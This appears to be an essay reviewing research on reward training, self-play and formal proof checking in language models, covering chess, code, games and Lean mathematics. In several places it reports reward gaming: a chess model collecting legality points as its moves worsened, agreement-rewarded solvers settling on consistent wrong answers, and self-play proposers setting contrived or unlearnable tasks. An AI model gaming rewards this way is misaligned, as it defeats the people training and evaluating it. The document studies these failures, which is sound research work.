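The pass@k curves for the base and trained models met at k = 256, where the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not quite. The trained model's choices therefore helped on more problems than its own pass@256 indicates, probably because the combination kept more of the base model's variety. This shows that the trained model's own pass@k can underestimate what the model learned, though Zhang and colleagues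 say it does not prove that reward created reasoning the base model could never produce.

### Chess as a less familiar domain

If reward mostly draws out what text taught, it should achieve less where text taught little. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested this with chess. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 puzzle positions. Each prompt gave the position in FEN, a compact notation, and listed the legal moves.

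One version of the reward gave 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, and it failed completely for two of the models. Another used a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. That network solves 95.4% of puzzles itself. This reward worked better, but every model levelled off at about 25–30% of puzzles solved. A chess network about as good as a strong club player solves 66.5%. Training two of the models first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3 did not raise the limit, and it made Llama worse.

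Hwang and colleagues then tested how much the untrained models knew. Given a position and one to five legal moves, the models had to write the resulting position in FEN. All of them scored 0%. When they had to choose the better of two moves, even the versions tuned to follow instructions got only 52% to 54% right, close to chance. The researchers conclude that the models lacked the chess knowledge that training with reward has to build on.

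The models probably know more than the 0% suggests. FEN represents the whole board as one string, with digits for runs of empty squares, so a model could follow a move and still get the string wrong. But planning several moves ahead is hard without keeping track of the board, and the near-chance results on choosing moves do not depend on writing FEN.

The plateau shows that reward on 19,200 positions could not make up for what Hwang and colleagues' models lacked. It does not show that reward cannot teach chess, since AlphaZero learned the game without any text. But AlphaZero played vastly more positions and could learn from its search as well as from results, whereas Hwang and colleagues' models had no search and never played out a game.

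### What reward improved in chess

Reward can teach a language model some of the rules of chess without making it choose better moves. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to reason about chess in internal vectors instead of words, then trained it further with a reward that penalised illegal moves and false claims of checkmate. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none, but the model chose Stockfish's best move no more often than before.

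The vectors seem to have contributed little. Replacing them with noise, or with one fixed vector for every position, left the share of legal moves unchanged. Kshirsagar concludes that reward improved the model's weights rather than its use of the intermediate reasoning. An earlier reward added points for legal moves to points for move quality. The model learned to collect the legality points, and its moves got worse.

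Written reasoning can be equally detached from the move. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a reward-trained model considered moving its king to f2, wrote in general terms about activating its rooks, and then played b2 to b3, which it had never discussed. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent this by also rewarding statements in the reasoning that a program can check, such as whether a move gives check or how the game is likely to continue.

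Reward was more effective after a model had learned from more chess text. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish to solve about 39,000 puzzles. They gave the solutions to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote explanations as if it were finding them itself. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved almost no puzzles before training, 40.9% after training on these explanations, and 48.1% after further training with pass/fail reward. With only 8,000 explanations and no reward, it solved 20.1%.

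Reward helped mainly on easier puzzles. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% at beginner level but fell from 26% to 22% at expert level, though each level had only 100 puzzles. Tang and colleagues suspect that the explanations of the hardest puzzles did not capture why the moves worked, so reward had little sound reasoning to strengthen.

### Larger and newer models

Some newer general models have far exceeded the plateau. On Tang and colleagues' 900 puzzles, GPT-5 solved 76.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 75.4%, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 25.6%. Tang and colleagues used different puzzles and prompts from Hwang and colleagues, and their prompts listed every piece individually in addition to the FEN, but these differences probably don't explain all of the improvement.

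In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested later models in whole games against chess programs. They estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, each model's first move avoided a serious mistake about 82% of the time.

Neither study shows how these models learned chess. Their training may have included more text about chess or rewards for chess, or they may have applied a general reasoning skill. Long reasoning does not seem to be enough without knowledge of the game. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used more tokens per puzzle than GPT-5 (14,400 versus about 12,200) but solved only 14.6% of the puzzles.

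Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, Queen, shows how much a small language model can gain from a network already trained to play chess. They connected a 3-billion-parameter language model to a Leela network so that it could use the network's activations while generating text. They trained the model first to answer questions about the board, then on explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol. Finally, they trained it for seven rounds on improved versions of its own explanations, using Stockfish to filter out mistakes. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

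To see what Leela contributed, the researchers trained an early version of their system that received a written list of the pieces instead. The share of puzzles on which its first move avoided a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The list described the position completely, so the difference came from the knowledge and board representation Leela had acquired in its own training.

Queen is better at choosing moves than at explaining them. When GPT-5.6-Sol rated explanations on their use of chess concepts, Queen's scored 2.76 out of 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol's own scored 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol may be biased towards its own style, but it also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro above Queen, at 3.30.

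### Controlling what a model has read

Commercial models are poor evidence about where an ability came from, because outsiders do not know exactly what text they were trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training chess models from scratch. The models, which had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games. They then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and were finally trained on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

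Models that predicted human games better before reward training also solved more puzzles after it. The models ranked almost the same on both measures, with a correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reward training. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on different amounts of text.

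On easy puzzles, reward mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it also brought correct moves with an initial probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles too, which helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

If reward raises a model's chance of making a correct move from 4% to 60%, the move may still not count as new under pass@k, which measures whether any of k attempts succeeds. On a puzzle that needs only that move, the model already had about a 48% chance of succeeding within 16 attempts before training. But training still changed what the model does on a single attempt, since it now usually finds a move it would probably have missed.

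Reward also changed how the models searched. They considered a wider range of moves, proposed better moves of their own, and predicted the opponent's replies better. They did not look further ahead, and still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves. Unlike AlphaZero, which has a separate search procedure, these models have to predict every position themselves.

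## Language models that set their own tasks

When a model is trained with pass/fail rewards, people usually have to supply the problems. AlphaZero did not need this because it played against itself. A language model can do something similar by setting its own tasks and using a code interpreter to compute the answers. Anything it learns this way must come from the interpreter or from text it had already been trained on.

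### One task from proposal to reward

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes a small Python program and an input for it. As the solver, it answers a question about them. Before the solver answers, a Python interpreter checks the task and produces the right answer.

Suppose the proposer writes the doubling loop as a function and chooses 3 as the input. The interpreter runs it twice. The training software rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on the two runs. This one returns 20 both times, so the software saves the program, input and output as a valid task. Each saved program can be used to create three kinds of question.

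| Task | The solver receives | The solver must supply | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and 3 | 20 | Compare with the recorded output |
| Find an input | The program and 20 | 3, or any input that gives 20 | Run the program on the proposed input |
| Write the program | A description and half of a set of input-output pairs | A program | Run it on all the pairs, including the hidden half |

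For the writing task, the proposer takes a stored program and adds more inputs and a short description. A solver shown only that 3 gives 20 might answer x + 17, but a hidden pair in which 4 gives 28 would expose the mistake. The shortcut 8x − 4 would pass, because the check covers only the program's output.

The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A valid proposal earns a reward that depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

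proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If two of eight attempts at the doubling task succeed, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderately difficult tasks, though the reward is highest for tasks the solver solves only rarely. Training then updates the same weights for both roles. The next prompts show the proposer a few stored tasks and ask for something different.

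### Results with no added tasks

The researchers tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. None of the training tasks came from these tests.

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 31.6% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 51.2% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 56.6% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
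| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 60.0% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.0% |

The 7B coder averaged 50.4% across code and mathematics, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Training on collected problems still gave better results on mathematics alone, where a model trained on 484,000 of them scored 45.8%.

"Zero data" means no added tasks. Every starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, and could hardly have written valid Python programs without it. The only example Zhao and colleagues gave the models was a function that returns its input unchanged, and they say even this was unnecessary.

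Much of the improvement in mathematics may therefore come from bringing out what the models had already learned from text. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5% to 38.4% in mathematics, close to the 37.0% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Llama gained much less, and Qwen models are also the ones that have improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Repeating the training with random rewards would help show how much the interpreter's answers contributed.

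Training the general-purpose 7B model to propose tasks made only a small difference. Its overall score was 46.8% with the full method and 45.4% when it was trained only to solve tasks and prompted to propose them. When output prediction was the only type of task, the score fell to 43.3%, so the variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than training the proposer.

### From simple games to mathematics

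Language models can also play games against themselves. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a resource-trading game. It reasons in writing before each move and is rewarded only for the result. Going first is an advantage in some games, so training compares each result with the average for that game and that side. Without this correction, the written reasoning shrank to almost nothing and accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

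With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger Qwen model raised the average to only 39.7%. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the trained model learned to beat it, winning 62.5% of games late in training. A model trained against a recent copy of itself kept winning about half the time.

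Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give usable answers. Before training, the model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against another Gemini model, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. Models that already had further training gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4.

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of reasoning. In transcripts from late in training, GPT-4.1 labelled 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions as using case-by-case analysis, but these similar frequencies don't show that the habit began in the games. *Stratagem* (2026) objects that winning often depends on rules specific to one game, such as "King beats Queen", which are no use in mathematics.

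In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison. They had a language model write 26 new games and checked each by having a second model program it independently from the same rules. They then trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games and SPIRAL's three, followed by self-play. They trained other copies to imitate Qwen3-32B solving ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. The table shows average scores on 13 tests.

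| Model | Before | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, games | Imitation, games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Training on games worked slightly better than training on ordinary problems for three of the models and clearly worse for Mistral-Nemo. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on the larger model's moves without its written reasoning, it scored 28.8%, well below its starting score. The models therefore seem to have learned mainly a way of reasoning in text. Even so, the 4B model scored higher on mathematics tests after training on games than after training on ordinary problems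 (45.7% against 40.6%), although 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. Imitation on SPIRAL's three games alone brought the same model only to 39.6% in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute that gap to arithmetic, since some of the new games score hands of cards with sums and remainders, which SPIRAL's games do not require.

### Planting and repairing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to real software projects, which are much closer to ordinary programming work than small Python functions or card games. The training started from a version of Code World Model that had not yet been trained by reward. The model has two roles, planting bugs and repairing them.

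The planting agent gets a project with no instructions for running its tests. It has to find the tests, get them to run, and plant a bug. For example, it might delete the code that reads dates and then remove the tests that would reveal the damage. The training software checks that the original project passes the tests, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The repairing agent then gets the broken project and the removed tests, which specify how the code should behave. It succeeds if all the tests pass. Some failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix, so the training also includes the kind of mistake that the model itself makes.

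The planter's reward is −1 if the bug fails the checks and −0.8 if the repairer always or never succeeds. Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of successful repairs, so a bug repaired in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.775.

After this training, the share of problems the model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set. It stayed ahead of a model trained for the same number of steps in the same projects, using problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. The result is more impressive because the test problems had English descriptions, which the self-play training never used.

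The model still depended on human work. Developers had written the projects and most of the tests that defined a correct repair. The most useful bugs came partly from the projects' histories, where the planter could undo an old fix. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the training was less effective. Rewarding the planter for any valid bug worked almost as well as basing its reward on the repairer's success rate. Training the proposer in Absolute Zero had a similarly small effect. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses more human material, first training its bug planter on examples built from problems that developers had already fixed.

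### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

In all these systems, something outside the model determines the result. A simpler method, which needs no outside check, is to have a model answer a question several times and reward the answers that agree with one another. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that this should help as long as the most common answer is more likely to be correct than a typical single answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that such rewards only make a model more likely to give the answers it already tends to give, so they help when its confidence matches its accuracy and otherwise reinforce its errors.

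A model can also easily produce answers that agree with each other but are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

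Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much self-play depends on the interpreter at each point in the loop. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to propose Python programs and predict their outputs, and varied three things:

- The solver's reward was either 1 for matching the interpreter's output or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer.
- The proposer earned more when the solver did worse, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
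- A filter either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or was switched off.

They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, in which a program that runs always returns the same whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the toy one.

| Proposer measured against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Toy language |
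|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Matching the interpreter | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Matching the interpreter | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Matching the interpreter | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the model improved under every reward. Without it, solvers rewarded for agreement drifted towards consistent but wrong answers. Within about 200 steps in Python, their attempts agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct. At that point every attempt gets the same reward, so GRPO can no longer correct the model.

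Solvers rewarded for matching the interpreter failed in Python for another reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output can change from run to run, for instance because Python does not always print the items of a set in the same order. Nobody could predict these outputs, so the solver learned nothing from the true answers. In the toy language, which has no such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting score. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than adjusting the reward. Their results support this for Python, but in the toy language rewarding solvers for matching the interpreter was enough to prevent collapse, even though they learned little.

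The filter also provides executable feedback, since it runs each program twice. Even the model in the third row, which never received a correct answer during training, depended on an interpreter to remove bad tasks. Its rise from 14% to 67% suggests that it could already work out many outputs. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form, because 14% is a very low start. Supplying the true answers added only 4 points in Python.

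A proposer with access to true answers can speed up the collapse. When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run that checked the proposer against the interpreter collapsed in fewer steps than the run that used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. This explanation is incomplete, because clean programs kept the solver accurate when the filter was on. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer also ended with the higher score, 38% against 18%.

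The researchers also let some of the rejected programs through. Admitting 20% of them from the start barely changed the Python score, but admitting 40% reduced it to 0.4%. In another run, they admitted none for the first 150 steps and 5% after that, and the score fell well below that of the fully filtered run. Admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm, so chance differences between runs may be large.

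### Valid tasks that teach little

Filtering can keep training stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps learning. In Pu and colleagues' fully filtered runs, learning slowed and then stopped as the supply of new problems ran out. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool.

Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of self-play differs from self-play in chess or Go, where each side has to keep improving to win. A proposer can get its highest reward while the solver learns nothing. If the solver is bad at long multiplication, the proposer can keep setting longer multiplications and no other tasks. A proposer that can edit tests could write one that passes at random 20% of the time, and no repair to the code could raise that rate. Checking that programs give the same result twice would rule out the random test, but the proposer could still set only multiplications.

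*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift towards contrived problems, even when a proof checker verified every solution. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that the solver's success rate does not measure how much the solver would learn from a task, so it is a poor guide to which tasks are worth setting.

An interpreter can check that a task has a definite answer and compute it, but it can't determine whether the task is worth learning from. Wei and colleagues imagine a person who learns only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of the language but would miss what real software contains, such as the solutions programmers have worked out over many years, because they don't follow from the rules of Python. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the proposer's tasks on large collections of real code and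 stopping self-play before the proposer settles into a narrow strategy.

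## Proof search with a formal checker

A formal proof covers every case, which a finite set of tests can't do for every input to a program, and software can check the proof completely. If correction by an environment is ever enough for understanding a domain, it should be enough in mathematics, where AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in 2026.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. This Lean proof shows that adding any natural number n to zero gives n:

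```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

Even a fact as obvious as 0 + n = n needs a proof because of how Lean defines addition. By definition, m + 0 is m, and m + (k + 1) is (m + k) + 1. The first rule gives n + 0 = n at once, but which rule applies to 0 + n depends on whether n is 0 or has the form k + 1.

Suppose a system first tries "rfl" alone, which works only if the two sides become identical once Lean applies the definitions. Lean rejects this step because neither part of the definition applies to 0 + n when n is unknown. The system then tries induction. Lean accepts the step and replaces the goal with two new ones. One is 0 + 0 = 0, which "rfl" proves. The other is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, assuming that 0 + k = k. The last line of the proof uses the definition to turn the left side into (0 + k) +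 1, then replaces 0 + k with k. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

A system that works this way gets feedback after every step, including a list of what it still has to prove. But Lean checks only that a step is valid. It would also accept a step that turned the goal into n = 0 + n and then another that turned it back. The system has to learn which valid steps lead to a proof, much as AlphaZero had to learn which legal moves are good.

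### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. A position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a proof step. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search explores the suggestions. Unlike a move in a board game, a step such as induction can create several goals, and it succeeds only if the system proves all of them.

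Training required far more formal problems than people had written. A language model therefore translated problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, producing 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some translations are bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. Suppose the original says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, and the translation leaves out "positive". The new statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can find this counterexample. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that led to a proof or disproof.

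For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the test. It can generate millions of variants of a problem and learn by trying to prove them. For an inequality in any number of variables, one variant might have only two. The system may prove some variants even if it fails every attempt at the original. In this way, it learns about the problem from its own attempts rather than from anything people wrote about it.

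Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two systems' combined score was at the level of a silver medallist. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers also note its limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

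AlphaProof learned from human work as well as from Lean's feedback. It started with formal proofs written by people, and its 80 million statements were based on problems people had written.

### Systems that make their own conjectures

A system can depend less on problems written by humans if it proposes its own theorems. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma trained one language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a known theorem and proposes a related statement. The prover attempts several proofs, and Lean checks them. The prover then trains on the accepted proofs, while the conjecturer trains on statements that the prover proved only occasionally. As the prover improves, old conjectures become too easy and the conjecturer has to find harder ones.

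The resulting model proved 28.5% of the problems in LeanWorkbook, a large collection translated into Lean. The previous best method, which trained only on existing problems, proved 13.2%. The conjecturer still used human theorems as starting points.

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia and colleagues (2024) went further with Minimo, an agent that started with only the axioms of a small area, such as arithmetic or group theory. It proposed its own conjectures, learned to prove them, and gradually moved on to harder ones. This is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics, and it shows that an agent can learn some mathematics from a checker without any human text. But Minimo's theorems were elementary, so the result does not show how far such learning can go.

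### Discoveries and translations in late 2026

AlphaProof relied on Lean at every step. Several of the new proofs of 2026 instead began as ordinary mathematical arguments, which were checked in Lean afterwards. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. For an earlier group of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments and staff helped to formalise the proofs.

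In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares the polynomials in the conjecture to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each term depends on a limited number of switches, and the reading stays between 0 and 1. The theorem is that if the reading varies, at least one switch must have a noticeable effect on it, however many switches there are. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run.

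Lean has also checked AI translations of existing human proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete formal proof, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days and largely on its own. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that Lean accepts it. But he writes in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that mathematically the proof "tells us essentially nothing", because it follows the early literature without adding to it.

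The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a harder test. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised it in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that one published argument had a problem that required a different approach.

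This case shows most clearly what a checker adds to training on text. A model trained only to predict the published papers would learn to reproduce their mistakes, whereas Lean rejects a step that does not follow. The repairs are harder to credit to the agents, because the agents worked from an initial blueprint under the direction of mathematicians and engineers.

### What the proofs reveal about training

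Developers have published very little about how they trained the models behind these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of results on 6 October. It gives the average amount of computation used, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but does not describe the training. OpenAI said that an earlier proof, about distances between points, came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Aaronson (2026), who co-posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that he does not know how much PSI's own system contributed and how much came from the Anthropic model.

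These models may have trained against Lean, but they also learned from a great deal of mathematical text. PSI acknowledges that its proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians. The results therefore cannot show how much the models learned from a checker. To measure that, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with and without Lean's feedback.

A checker also makes rare successes much more useful, because it can pick out the attempts that work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems to get the 372 results in the October release. When failures can be discarded automatically, the model doesn't need to recognise them, so a published proof doesn't show that the model can tell when an attempt has failed.

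### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone translating the theorem into Lean mistakenly added the condition that c is smaller than a. The translated statement would be true, but trivially so, because aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof, and its feedback would not show that the original theorem remained unproved.

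noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this kind of mistake as producing a theorem that is "true and off target". Other loopholes are easier to close. A Lean file can contain "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, or assume extra axioms, but software can search for both. The main files for OpenAI's ten results had no "sorry" and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking that a statement means what its title says still requires someone who knows the mathematics to read it.

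How hard that is depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and needs only whole numbers and powers. The classification of finite simple groups requires definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any definition could change the result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work. But a May 2026 paper by Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

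A formal proof may also cover less than its announcement claims. In December, OpenAI published a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers claim much more, including that infinitely many exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* similarly found that OpenAI's published proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was narrower than the original announcement.

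Bender and Koller's distinction between an expression and the intent behind it applies almost exactly here. Lean can determine whether a proof establishes an expression, but it has no access to what the mathematician meant by that expression.

### Which theorems and definitions are worth having

Lean accepts proofs of both 0 + n = n and 0 + 0 + n = n. A mathematician would put only the simpler one in a library, because many later proofs can use it and the other follows from it immediately. Unlike chess, which has a built-in measure of success, Lean has no score for how useful or interesting a theorem is.

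Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's whole mathematics library. Buzzard's project had promised to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to that library and to produce a document that would let people explore the modern proof. The AI proof did neither, and most of this work remains, according to the Xena blog. A definition that works for one proof may be awkward to use in many later ones, and an agent rewarded only for finishing the first proof has no incentive to choose a better definition.

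Developers could reward short proofs, or lemmas that other proofs reuse. These measures would capture part of what mathematicians value, but they can be misleading. A technical lemma used many times in one enormous proof might score higher than an idea that matters in several fields, and the value of a new definition may become clear only decades later.

### Proofs that people have not understood

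On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration about AI's effects on mathematics, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. As the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the medallists regard solving a problem as a proxy for conceptual understanding. People who solve a famous problem usually have to invent new methods, which others then explain and simplify until students can learn them. If AI settles many problems quickly, it could interrupt this process and deprive students of problems through which they learn to do research.

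Henry Yuen's experience illustrates the concern about training. Yuen proved part of a result about quantum games in 2016 and always meant to return to the rest, but OpenAI announced a proof first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls learning a lot of mathematics from the problem, and also that hard problems were within reach. Yuen presumed the new proof was correct before reading it.

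Aaronson likewise believed the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture without yet understanding it, partly because Lean had accepted it and partly because other experts had understood it. Those experts included four researchers at MIT and Stanford who had proved a related special case in August. They told PSI that the proof combines several lines of earlier work in "a rather magical way", and they soon wrote an exposition of it. An AI proof therefore need not be opaque, though the people who extracted the ideas from this one so quickly were specialists who already knew the surrounding work.

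Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, computer-assisted proofs, and arguments too long for one person to absorb. Many people may have to work together to interpret an AI proof, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups, and Nguyen does not think this is necessarily a defect.

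Nguyen's historical point is persuasive, but it doesn't address the worry about speed. People can take years to interpret one difficult proof, so they can't keep up with hundreds of new ones a month. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

The medallists are concerned with what people understand, not what the systems understand. A better test of the systems' understanding would be to ask them to explain a proof's main idea, predict which assumptions it doesn't need, or adapt it to another problem. PSI's system improved its own result twice while working on related questions. This suggests it could reuse some of what it had found, although the improvements stayed close to the original problem.

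### Experience from outside mathematics

Finding a proof of a given formal statement does not seem to require any experience outside mathematics. The axioms and rules of inference fix the meaning of words such as "and" and determine whether each step is valid, and Lean applies them in full. Observing the physical world would not make an invalid step valid. Minimo made progress using only axioms and rules of inference. Other systems learned from human text, which saved them from rediscovering centuries of methods, but the text mostly supplied more mathematics.

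AI systems have inherited questions such as the local smoothing conjecture and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by reading about them or receiving them from people. The first grew out of the study of waves, and Aaronson and Ambainis posed the second because they wanted to know what quantum computers could do. A system with only axioms and a checker could in principle reach the same theorems, but its feedback would not show that they were more worth proving than endless other true statements.

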